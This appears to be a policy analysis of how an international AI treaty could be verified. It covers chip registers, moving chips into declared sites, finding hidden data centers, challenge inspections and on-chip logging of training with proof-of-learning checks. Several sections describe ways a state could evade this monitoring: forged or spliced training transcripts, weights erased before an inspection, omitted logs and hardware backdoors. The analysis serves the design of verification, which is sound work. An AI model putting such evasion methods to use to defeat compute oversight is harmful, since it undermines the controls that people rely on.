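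Adoption has begun for export control. Nvidia plans to require location verification from AI cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported chips. In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

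In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating the act as part of its annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee version would let officials choose periodic site audits instead of pings. Rehman objects that owners can prepare for visits they can predict, and wants inspections at random or at very short notice. The same objection would apply to predictable audits under a treaty.

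### Comparing the register with the world's chips

No international chip register exists yet. The best public substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which starts from the main chip companies' sales and estimates who owns the chips using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from it.

| Owner | Frontier chips (millions) | Share |
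|---|---|---|
| Named companies outside China | 15.7 | 78% |
| Buyers based in China | 1.12 | 6% |
| All others | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million chips is almost certainly a count of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which is consistent with that figure. The difference matters because a register lists physical chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a million H100-equivalents could be as few as 430,000 TPUv7s. Epoch AI also compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit numbers, so the two methods would give some chips different ratings.

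The Chinese figure covers only purchases through official channels. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would raise China's total to about 1.8 million. It would not raise the world total, because the smuggled chips were first sold to buyers elsewhere and are already counted, many of them probably in the table's last row.

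Most of the chips in that row are unlikely to be secret. Their owners include smaller AI cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and scientific laboratories, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, that would be 850,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the row. Under a treaty, companies like this would presumably declare their chips in the first 120 days.

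Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further research would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, and treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This is a reasonable first estimate, but it is not a measurement.

The uncertainty about Google's own chips alone is larger, since Epoch AI estimates them at between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Some of the remainder may also be in transit, because Epoch AI generally counts a chip as sold when it reaches the vendor's immediate customer, which can be weeks or months before it is installed.

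The limit could also be too low. A chip's buyer may be known when its location is not, and Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only about 15% of the total. A company could buy chips openly and then move some of them to a secret site, perhaps on its government's orders. Those chips would still count among the 15.7 million with a known owner. The number of chips without a known owner is therefore not evidence that a hidden data center exists, and one could exist even if that number were smaller.

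Even a very good reconciliation would miss enough chips to run an acquired model. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of the world's capacity, about 20,000 H100-equivalents would still be missing. At three H100s per copy, they could run more than 6,000 copies of the invented model.

### What a perfect register shows about an acquired model

A perfect register would list every chip in the world and its location. It would show how much computing capacity each country has, and so roughly how many copies of a given model the country could run and how fast, but not which models are present there.

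A chip count puts an upper limit on how much training a state could have done. This limit can expose a state with few chips that falsely claims to have trained a model itself, but it is of little use against a state with many. China's 1.12 million officially purchased H100-equivalents could in theory perform 10²⁷ operations, the loosest training limit in any of the drafts, in about ten days, so almost any model found in China could plausibly have been trained there.

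A chip's owner is also not always its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies, and Epoch AI assigns those chips to the cloud companies. A state with stolen weights could likewise rent chips abroad to run the model, and those chips would appear in another country's register.

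## Moving chips into declared sites and searching for the rest

Even an accurate register of chips would be hard to check if the chips sat in thousands of offices, laboratories and server rooms. Article V of the MIRI draft therefore requires each party to gather its larger sets of chips into declared sites. Scher and colleagues consider this the only feasible approach at present, short of destroying the world's AI chips, because a competent state could tamper with the security features of current chips. They estimate that chips secure enough to monitor remotely would take another two to five years to develop. Chips gathered in a few places would also be easier to disable if a country broke the agreement.

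### Which chips have to move

The rule applies to covered chip clusters, which are those above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over any network. Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, so two of these servers in one building are exactly at the limit, and a third exceeds it. Every supercomputer is covered, and so is a single GB200 NVL72, a newer Nvidia system that links 72 chips.

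Most chips would stay where they are. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become a declared site once it has monitoring equipment and adequate protection against chip removal. The owner keeps the building and the chips, and may still use them for permitted work such as running old models. If inspectors can't monitor a building properly, its chips must go elsewhere.

Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents must move into shared facilities, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could buy the chips or offer incentives such as cheap electricity. Scher and colleagues do not specify what happens to clusters between 1,000 and 10,000.

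Article V also bars a party from spreading its chips over so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it lets the CTB order further consolidation. One suggested standard is that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

Other countries would inspect sites, check inventories and accompany chips in transit. A government can force its companies to hand over sales records and report their clusters, but that doesn't reassure a rival who suspects the government itself of hiding chips.

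Sets of chips at or below the limit may stay outside declared sites. Their owners must not combine them into larger clusters, move them to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Article V does not prohibit running a model on these chips.

### Where the limit of 16 comes from

Scher and colleagues justify the limit mainly by how long a cluster of that size would take to train a model. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. They assume that the owner trains at 8-bit precision and achieves half the theoretical speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips would then perform

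16 × 2 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that speed, the cluster would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. An owner of unregistered chips could therefore easily reach the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

They had other reasons for not setting the limit lower. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. Smaller clusters are also harder to find, and the search may already become quite difficult below 100 chips. Still, the CTB could lower the limit, perhaps to eight. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed to a third each year, the equivalent limit would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and below two after two.

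The two-year figure applies to a model trained from scratch. An acquired model falls under the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP, which the same 16 chips could reach in 73 days if they had enough memory to train the model. The calculation sets no limit on running the model. At three H100s per copy, the 16 chips could run five copies of the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model.

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposed a second limit, on memory. A cluster would also be covered if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This is meant to make training a large model across many small, unregistered clusters more expensive and easier to detect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) likewise recommends limits on both memory and computing capacity, along with chip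 tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

The memory limit was designed to restrict training, but it would also cap the size of the model an unregistered cluster could hold. The cap is high, since the hypothetical model needs less than a sixth of the permitted memory.

### One deadline or several

The 120-day deadline for the register also applies to moving chips into declared sites. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a staged plan that starts with the largest clusters. The table compares the plan's deadlines with the time a cluster of each size would need to complete a banned training run, under the same assumptions as before. The power figures use the ratio of about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

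| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline in the staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, each cluster's deadline for coming under monitoring falls at about the time it could have finished a banned run. The plan also covers most of the world's chips quickly, because relatively few large sites hold the vast majority of them.

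The timetables in Article V and the appendix conflict for small clusters. A party that followed the appendix could leave a cluster of 50 chips unregistered for nearly two years, but it would be in breach of Article V from day 120. Negotiators would have to choose one timetable.

Moving chips in stages leaves more time to hide them, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A single deadline would reduce that risk but may be unrealistic. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate large data centers within days or weeks, but moving chips out of small ones could take longer because the receiving sites may need more capacity. If honest governments also miss the deadline, lateness is no longer a sign of cheating.

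The staged plan seems better, as long as nobody can move chips freely in the meantime. Article V already requires the CTB to approve every transfer, and the plan would send inspectors to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips.

### How small a hidden site can be and still be found

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as smaller clusters begin to matter, finding hidden chips becomes infeasible before the other two tasks do. If inspectors track new chips successfully, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no more chips would reach hidden sites.

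#### Satellites and electricity

Cooling equipment is the most recognisable part of a large data center from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also lists backup generators and electrical substations as features that distinguish AI data centers in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW), and Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that it would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres with large chillers or rows of cooling towers. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

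A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site's cooling looks like ordinary commercial air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW and expect it to become much worse below that.

They support this with results from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centers. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

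Four facilities are a small sample, since a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained no facilities between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

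In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Infrared images could help identify data centers, because one that runs around the clock may stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

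Electricity records provide an independent check if power companies cooperate. A site using 10 MW day and night would show up clearly, but so would smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, few enough that inspectors could realistically visit them. The estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and a load of that size would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone.

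Whether a detection limit of 10 MW is good enough depends on what the treaty bans. A site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest limit in any of the drafts, but just over a day to reach 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore contribute much to enforcing a loose treaty. But they would probably miss a site a tenth of that size, which could complete a run banned under the MIRI draft in 12 days.

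#### Records and witnesses

The search for smaller sites depends on documents and people. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain records and whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every size down to 16 chips. Investigators would start by comparing several years of sales records from chip and server makers with what each buyer had declared. They could also interview the technicians who build and maintain data centers.

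*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests adding records from the suppliers of other specialised data center equipment. It also suggests that inspectors verify the design of facilities, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, to check that a declared data center has no hidden rooms containing undeclared chips.

The high rating for whistleblowers at the smallest sizes seems optimistic, because smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Even fairly large sites can escape public notice. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. Satellite detection becomes reliable at 10 MW, a tenth of that size.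 The gap probably exists because recognising a data center in an image is easier than knowing where to look.

#### When a state is hiding the site

The 10 MW figure assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to, inspectors cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe deliberate concealment as under-investigated.

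Plan A is a deal between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, although they need not all be in one place. The estimate is less precise than it sounds. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about them.

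### Challenge inspections

Satellite images, sales records and tips can make a party suspect a particular building, but someone usually has to go inside to confirm the suspicion. Scher and colleagues note that anyone who enters a large data center will immediately recognise it as one.

Under Article XI, the suspicious country can first ask the other for an explanation, which the other must provide within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the suspicious country can request a challenge inspection under Article X. The request goes to the agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China.

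Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, other parties may watch the site and check any people or vehicles that leave it. The party that asked for the inspection and the party under inspection must both approve the team. Each country can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes the number.

The main weakness is that the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China can each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not adopt its voting rule. Under that rule, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. This would suit an AI agreement better, but the Council has only two members and would first need more. Under the draft, a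 suspicious government could treat a refusal as evidence of cheating but still could not inspect the site.

The annual quota of twenty visits is a smaller problem. Twenty is enough if intelligence agencies can identify the right buildings, but far too few for a systematic search, since checking 500 candidate buildings in one country would take 25 years. MIRI also mentions random inspections by the United States and China, but Article X as drafted allows challenge inspections only in response to credible information.

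Two other provisions help the side that is searching. An undeclared cluster above the limit breaches Article V whatever it is computing, so the party requesting an inspection needs evidence only of the chips, not of illegal training. Parties also promise not to deliberately hide sites from each other's satellites and other remote sensing, so proof that a country had done so would be evidence of a violation even before anyone knew what was inside the site.

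### Searching for an acquired model

Consolidation puts some limit on the use of a stolen model. A party that wants to run thousands of copies needs thousands of chips, so it must either use declared sites or hide a large illegal cluster. If inspectors find it, they have a clear violation even if the cluster's owner has never trained anything.

But the search is designed to find clusters large enough for training. Satellites reliably detect only clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a party could run several copies of the invented model without breaking Article V. Under the staged plan, it could also leave a cluster of just under 100 chips, enough to run about 30 copies, unregistered for most of two years.

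A small operation also needs few technicians and little equipment, so there are fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer purchases for investigators to trace. The memory amendment would do little to change this, because separate copies of a model can work independently, whereas chips that train one model together have to exchange large amounts of data.

An inspection that finds the chips might still miss the model. In the 24 hours before inspectors enter, a party could not remove thousands of chips from a site under observation, but it could erase the weights. Inspectors who found the chips without the weights would correctly conclude that the party had broken Article V, but they would probably take the site for a training site and might never learn that the party had stolen a model.

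If the party has many declared chips, it can run the model in a declared data center and doesn't need a hidden site. A search for undeclared chips wouldn't reveal this, so detection would depend on how inspectors monitor the use of declared chips.

The search could be more useful when inspectors have found a suspicious model and want to know where it came from. If the party's declared chips could not have trained the model, ruling out hidden chips would point to an outside source. If inspectors could rule out any hidden site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, the largest site that might remain could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A model that clearly took much more would then probably have come from outside, unless the party had combined several hidden sites. But if inspectors can't rule out a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, three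 times the loosest proposed limit, hidden training remains a plausible explanation for almost any model they find.

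## Logging training on the chip and checking the log

Counting the chips at a declared site does not show what they compute. Shavit's 2023 design gets that evidence from the chips themselves, in five steps:

1. Each chip occasionally logs a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
2. The chip's owner keeps a transcript of every training run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register and read their logs.
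4. The owner produces a transcript to match each logged snapshot.
5. The two sides run part of the training again to confirm the match.

Article VII of the MIRI draft lets the CTB use on-chip mechanisms and re-run declared work, but does not say how either would work. Shavit explains how both would work and lists the problems he could not solve.

### What the chip logs

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. The hypothetical 100-billion-weight model, split across three H100s, would take up about 67 gigabytes on each. During training, every chip updates its shard at each step, so its memory always holds a recent version of that shard.

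Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the shard to the owner's storage. The firmware also computes a hash, a short code calculated from the shard. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different shard with the same hash. The chip stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The verifier doesn't see the weights at this stage, but it can later demand the original shard and check it against the hash.

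Snapshots have to be taken at random times because an owner who knew when the next one was due could load harmless weights just beforehand. They also have to be rare because each one briefly freezes a chip, and in a large training run all the other chips may have to wait for it. Shavit's calculations assume an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days.

This depends on the chip running the right firmware. The chip would have to reject any version the chipmaker hadn't signed, and the chipmaker would sign only versions that keep the log. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. The firmware must also identify which part of the memory holds the weights, and this location varies between programs.

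A state with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat these protections. But most such attacks visibly damage the chip, so Shavit relies on physical inspection to detect them. The inspector confirms the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. If the owner doesn't want foreigners in its data center, it can remove the storage devices and send the server to a neutral site.

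### From a snapshot to a training history

Inspectors can learn almost nothing from a hash of one shard without the training transcript. The transcript contains the settings of the run, the training data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights, saved at intervals. The settings include the random seed, a number that fixes every random choice the program makes. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so two unrelated runs would practically never produce the same one. If training as the transcript describes produces the logged shard, the transcript is very probably the history of that run. The inspectors can then work out how much computation the run used, examine the data, and test the finished model.

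Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. It also wouldn't give exactly the same weights, because small hardware-level differences accumulate. Shavit therefore adapts proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). People can use it to settle disputes over who owns a model, because the party that trained the model has a record of the training that a thief would normally lack.

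The verifier first checks that the initial weights look random. It then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W₁ and W₂. Starting from W₁, it trains on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps and arrives at its own version of the second checkpoint, W₂′. The transcript passes if

distance between W₂ and W₂′ < ε

Fang and colleagues explain in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that the tolerance ε must be larger than the differences hardware noise causes, but much smaller than the distance between the results of two runs with different random choices.

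Suppose the transcript of the invented model divides its training into 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats ten of them. That takes 1% of the original computation, or 6 × 10²² FLOP, which 100 H100s could do in a week at full theoretical speed.

The owner will not want to show its data and weights to foreign inspectors. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have checked and cut off from the outside world. The owner first hands over only hashes of the transcript, and the verifier chooses which segments to test. The owner then loads the real files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, repeats the training and reports only pass or fail. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

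### How an owner could forge a transcript

A transcript can pass these tests and still be false. Later researchers, including Fang and colleagues, forged proofs that passed the original version of proof-of-learning. So far the method relies on rules of thumb, and no one has proved that forgery is hard.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing some of the data points in a training log with others that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. A developer could use this to hide that it had trained on forbidden data, because repeating the logged steps with the substitutes would still give nearly the same checkpoints.

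Another forgery joins segments from two different runs. Each segment is genuine, so only the join would fail a test. In the example with 1,000 segments, ten random tests would have a 1% chance of including a single false join. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, therefore recommends checks on every segment that take little computation. It also describes an attack in which an owner could submit a "training" program that simply copies the expected weights from its data file into memory.

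An arms-control verifier faces a harder problem than a court deciding who owns a model. In Shavit's setting, the cheater trained the model and can work from the true transcript, and a government might spend more on forging a transcript than the training originally cost. Shavit calls the kind of proof he needs a "proof-of-training-transcript" and leaves finding a secure one to future research.

He suggests requiring the owner to generate the initial weights of every run from a short seed with a publicly known method. This would prevent it from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. He also suggests requiring the owner to commit to its settings and data before training begins, with the chip logging a hash of the commitment. The owner could not then invent a training history to fit a snapshot, because it would have committed before any snapshot existed.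 Committing in advance works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which the model often generates its own training data during the run.

Baker and colleagues add further checks, such as requiring a verifiably random order for the data and testing whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data. They consider these defences powerful but note that researchers have tested them in only a few experiments. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. An owner who submits a false transcript without knowing how inspectors will test it takes a considerable risk.

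### How many chips to inspect

The basic arithmetic is the same as for random return requests: if 1% of a party's chips hold evidence of a violation, 300 random inspections find at least one of them with about 95% probability. More generally, if a share q of the chips holds evidence, finding some of it with probability p takes

number of inspections ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Shavit's contribution is to work out q for a forbidden training run. If the run lasts for one inspection period of T days,

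q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T))

H is the amount of computation the verifier wants to detect, a is the computation one chip can do in a day, C is the number of chips the party owns, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The first factor is the smallest share of its chips that the party could use for the run. The second is the chance that a chip in the run logged at least one snapshot, which is 95% for a 30-day run with an average of one snapshot every ten days.

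The table applies Shavit's formula to a party with 1.12 million H100s, roughly China's official purchases in H100-equivalents. It assumes monthly inspections and a 90% chance of detection.

| H (FLOP) | Chips needed to do it in 30 days | Inspections per month | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI limit) | 386 | 7,000 | 86,000 |
| 10²⁵ (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 3,860 | 700 | 8,500 |
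| 10²⁷ (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 386,000 | 6 | 71 |

The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit. A snapshot from before a run reached the limit isn't evidence of a violation, since the owner could have stopped there. The run must therefore use the same amount of computation again for the verifier to be sure of catching a snapshot from past the limit. To guarantee catching runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, a treaty would have to set its limit at half that and double the number of inspections.

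Even the strictest limit looks practical to enforce. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so 86,000 inspections would take 86 people. He also estimates that finding a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

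A party can't make detection much less likely by using fewer chips for longer. If it uses half as many chips for twice as long, each inspection is less likely to sample one of them, but there are twice as many rounds of inspections. Shavit finds that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its original length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. Several companies could instead split a run, each contributing a small share of its chips. Inspectors would then have to sample the companies' chips as if they all belonged to one company.

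These results hold because a training run of a given size needs a minimum amount of chip time, but running a finished model has no such minimum.

### Whether a chip running an acquired model needs a transcript

A thief who copied only the weights has no training transcript. Running the stolen model on a monitored chip would therefore expose it if the rules required a transcript for every snapshot of every model, but Shavit's paper does not include that requirement.

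Shavit's main text covers chips used for training. Shavit exempts unrelated work, such as climate modelling, from oversight, but concedes that the system has no straightforward way to tell exempt work from training. In a footnote on this problem, Shavit adds that the weights of a model running inference "could be snapshotted and retroactively verified", much like those of a model in training. Shavit presents this as an easy extension, but doesn't require it or discuss whose transcript a person using someone else's model would provide.

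A shard from a small training run looks like a shard from a large one. According to another footnote, the owner must therefore keep transcripts for every run whose snapshots inspectors might find, even small ones.

| Case | What Shavit writes | What follows for an acquired model |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on a monitored chip | Snapshots possible, but not required | Recorded only if the treaty adopts this option |
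| Small training run on a monitored chip | Transcript required | Light post-training is recorded and needs a transcript |
| Model older than the system | No rule | The holder can claim that the model is old |
| Bought or openly released model | No rule | The holder can claim to have obtained it lawfully |
| Chips set aside for education, small-scale research or non-AI work | Some must be exempt for now | Not recorded |
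| Chips without the security features, and consumer chips | Outside the system | Not recorded |

If the firmware logs only training, a party can run an acquired model unchanged and the system will neither record nor flag it. If it also logs inference, the system will record the model when it runs on monitored chips. Whether the system flags the model then depends on how inspectors treat a missing training transcript.

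A missing transcript is incriminating for a training run, and Shavit compares it to refusing to cooperate with a financial audit. It could be innocent when an organisation is only running a model, because most organisations that run a large model did not train it. A company running DeepSeek-R1, for example, has the public weights but no record of how DeepSeek produced them. Flagging every missing transcript would implicate thousands of honest users, so inspectors would have to accept other explanations. They could check an openly released model against the public file. But if the holder of a closed model claimed to have a confidential licence from the developer, inspectors could not disprove this without asking the developer.

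The missing rule is about a model's origin. Baker and colleagues list a similar rule among their possible checks on declared work, that any model a party uses for large-scale inference should have a declared training history. Under such a rule, buyers of lawful models would need a way to refer to the developer's training history without having it themselves, perhaps through a certificate that the developer gives to the inspectorate.

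#### If the holder modifies the model

An acquired model is much easier to flag if its holder post-trains it, because post-training is a form of training and so Shavit's design clearly covers it. The holder could provide a genuine transcript of the post-training. But that transcript would start from the finished weights of somebody else's model, and Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a known seed.

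Taken literally, this rule would also reject every adaptation of an openly released model. A workable version would need a list of existing models that parties may start from, with a hash of each. A stolen model would not be on the list, so inspectors would flag it the first time they sampled a chip that had logged its post-training, even if they didn't know who had made the model. A thief could avoid this by running the model unchanged or modifying it on exempt chips.

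#### If the holder produces a false or borrowed transcript

Proof-of-learning was partly a response to model theft. Fang and colleagues explain that it makes more work for a thief, who has to generate a proof for a model someone else trained. The successful forgeries show that this obstacle is weaker than its designers hoped.

A limit on training adds another difficulty for the thief. A convincing transcript of the invented model would describe 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, six times the MIRI limit, so the thief would be admitting to a banned training run to hide a theft that the draft doesn't forbid. The thief would do better to claim that the run took place before the treaty. Under the looser limits, the forged run would be legal, and the thief would only need enough chips to make it believable.

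A secret partner can hand over the real transcript with the weights, which a thief usually can't. Every segment would then pass, because the training did happen, though on someone else's chips. Shavit's procedure would miss this, because inspectors start from a snapshot and request the matching transcript. They could also start from the transcript and look for the snapshots that the run should have left. Training the invented model takes about 70,000 H100-days at full speed, which would leave roughly 7,000 snapshots if it were done on the owner's chips. If there were none from the training period, the model must have come from elsewhere or from unmonitored chips. This check would take little effort, and a treaty concerned with acquired models should include it.

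#### The chance of sampling the right chip

Even if chips logged inference, inspectors could miss a stolen model because they would check only a sample of the chips. If the owner honestly reported the logs of all its chips, even a single copy of the model would appear in them. But a party with a stolen model has a reason to leave some logs out, and detection would then depend on inspectors choosing a chip that had run the model.

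The 7,000 monthly inspections in the table are enough to find a training run on 386 chips. One copy of the invented model runs on only three of the 1.12 million chips, so inspectors would have a less than 2% chance each month of finding a snapshot of it. The chance would rise to 83% for 100 copies on 300 chips and almost 100% for 1,000 copies. Under the loosest limit, there would be only six inspections a month, and inspectors would miss even 1,000 copies more than 98% of the time.

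Brief use is even harder to detect. With one snapshot per chip every ten days, a party that ran a single copy for one day would have a 74% chance of leaving no snapshot. The treaty could require more frequent snapshots for inference, though this would slow inference somewhat.

A hash would also be poor evidence of where a model came from. If the developer had split the weights over a different number of chips than the thief, none of their hashes would match. Rounding the weights to a lower precision would change every hash too. Inspectors would have to obtain the shard of weights itself and compare it with the developer's weights to attribute the model.

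### How close on-chip logging is to working

Many AI chips already have some of the necessary features. Nvidia's H100 checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and has a form of confidential computing, which protects code and data even from the machine's owner and can certify what program ran. Baker and colleagues report that developers have already released a limited version of certificates that link a model to the code and data that produced it. They propose extending these certificates to inference, so that a chip could attest which model produced a given output.

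The difficulty is making these features withstand a government. Baker and colleagues list four open problems for this layer of verification:

- Software on the chip has to identify the model, the data and the code even when the owner disguises them.
- Inspectors need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design.
- Engineers have to develop security components that outsiders can examine thoroughly.
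- Chipmakers have to build those components into their leading products.

The security record of such hardware so far is discouraging. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but a flaw in the silicon may require replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues warn that millions of chips could need replacing.

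Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility. Three of the mechanisms a treaty would need most are proof-of-training, secure certificates of a chip's work, and on-chip counting of operations. The taxonomy places all three in "requires R&D", the second lowest of four categories, which is for plausible ideas that have no working prototype. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, but according to a 2024 paper by Petrie and colleagues, which Ansari cites, Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet cover jobs that use several chips at once. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

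Ansari doubts that even a capable state would attack its chips one by one, because editing thousands of them in a laboratory is implausibly expensive. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture is a more serious danger. It would affect every chip of that type, and random sampling would not detect it because all the chips would look equally intact. This is a particular problem for an agreement between the United States and China, because the chipmaker signs the firmware and each side would have reason to suspect that the other's chipmakers were working with their government.

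#### How long it would take

The usual estimates of development time come from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the American think tank CNAS. Scher and colleagues took their figure of two to five years from it. That figure is for an ideal solution against a capable state that would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions could be ready within months. Scher and colleagues, writing in 2025, were not aware of significant progress since the report, so they counted the two to five years from 2025.

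Ansari takes a different figure from the same report, 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. The two figures may refer to different levels of security, since the report gives estimates for several. A forecasting blog, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, is slightly more optimistic than Scher and colleagues. It cites some progress since 2024 and would take about a year off the estimate for an ideal solution, but stresses that there is little public information about the security of current products.

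Instead of waiting for new chips, Scher and colleagues hope to retrofit existing ones in one to two years, if inspectors are already tracking them. Scher and Thiergart describe another option, a separate secure processor that would be mounted with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and could save the snapshots. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Counting from late 2025, a system would be working in late 2028 if development took two years and retrofitting took one, or in late 2034 if development took five years and the wait for new chips took four.

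Delay makes the problem larger, because every chip sold in the meantime lacks the new features. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore considers major changes to chip designs less promising than smaller ones. It also warns that if each chip wrongly reported tampering once in ten years, a site with 10,000 chips would produce almost three false alarms a day.

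Belfield leaves on-chip features to the third phase of his Secure Chips Agreement because they take a long time to develop. He would use them partly to make models harder to steal. For example, a developer could encrypt its weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them, and a thief who copied the file could not run it. If this worked, it would protect against theft better than any log, but a developer that wanted to give its model to another state could still provide the key.

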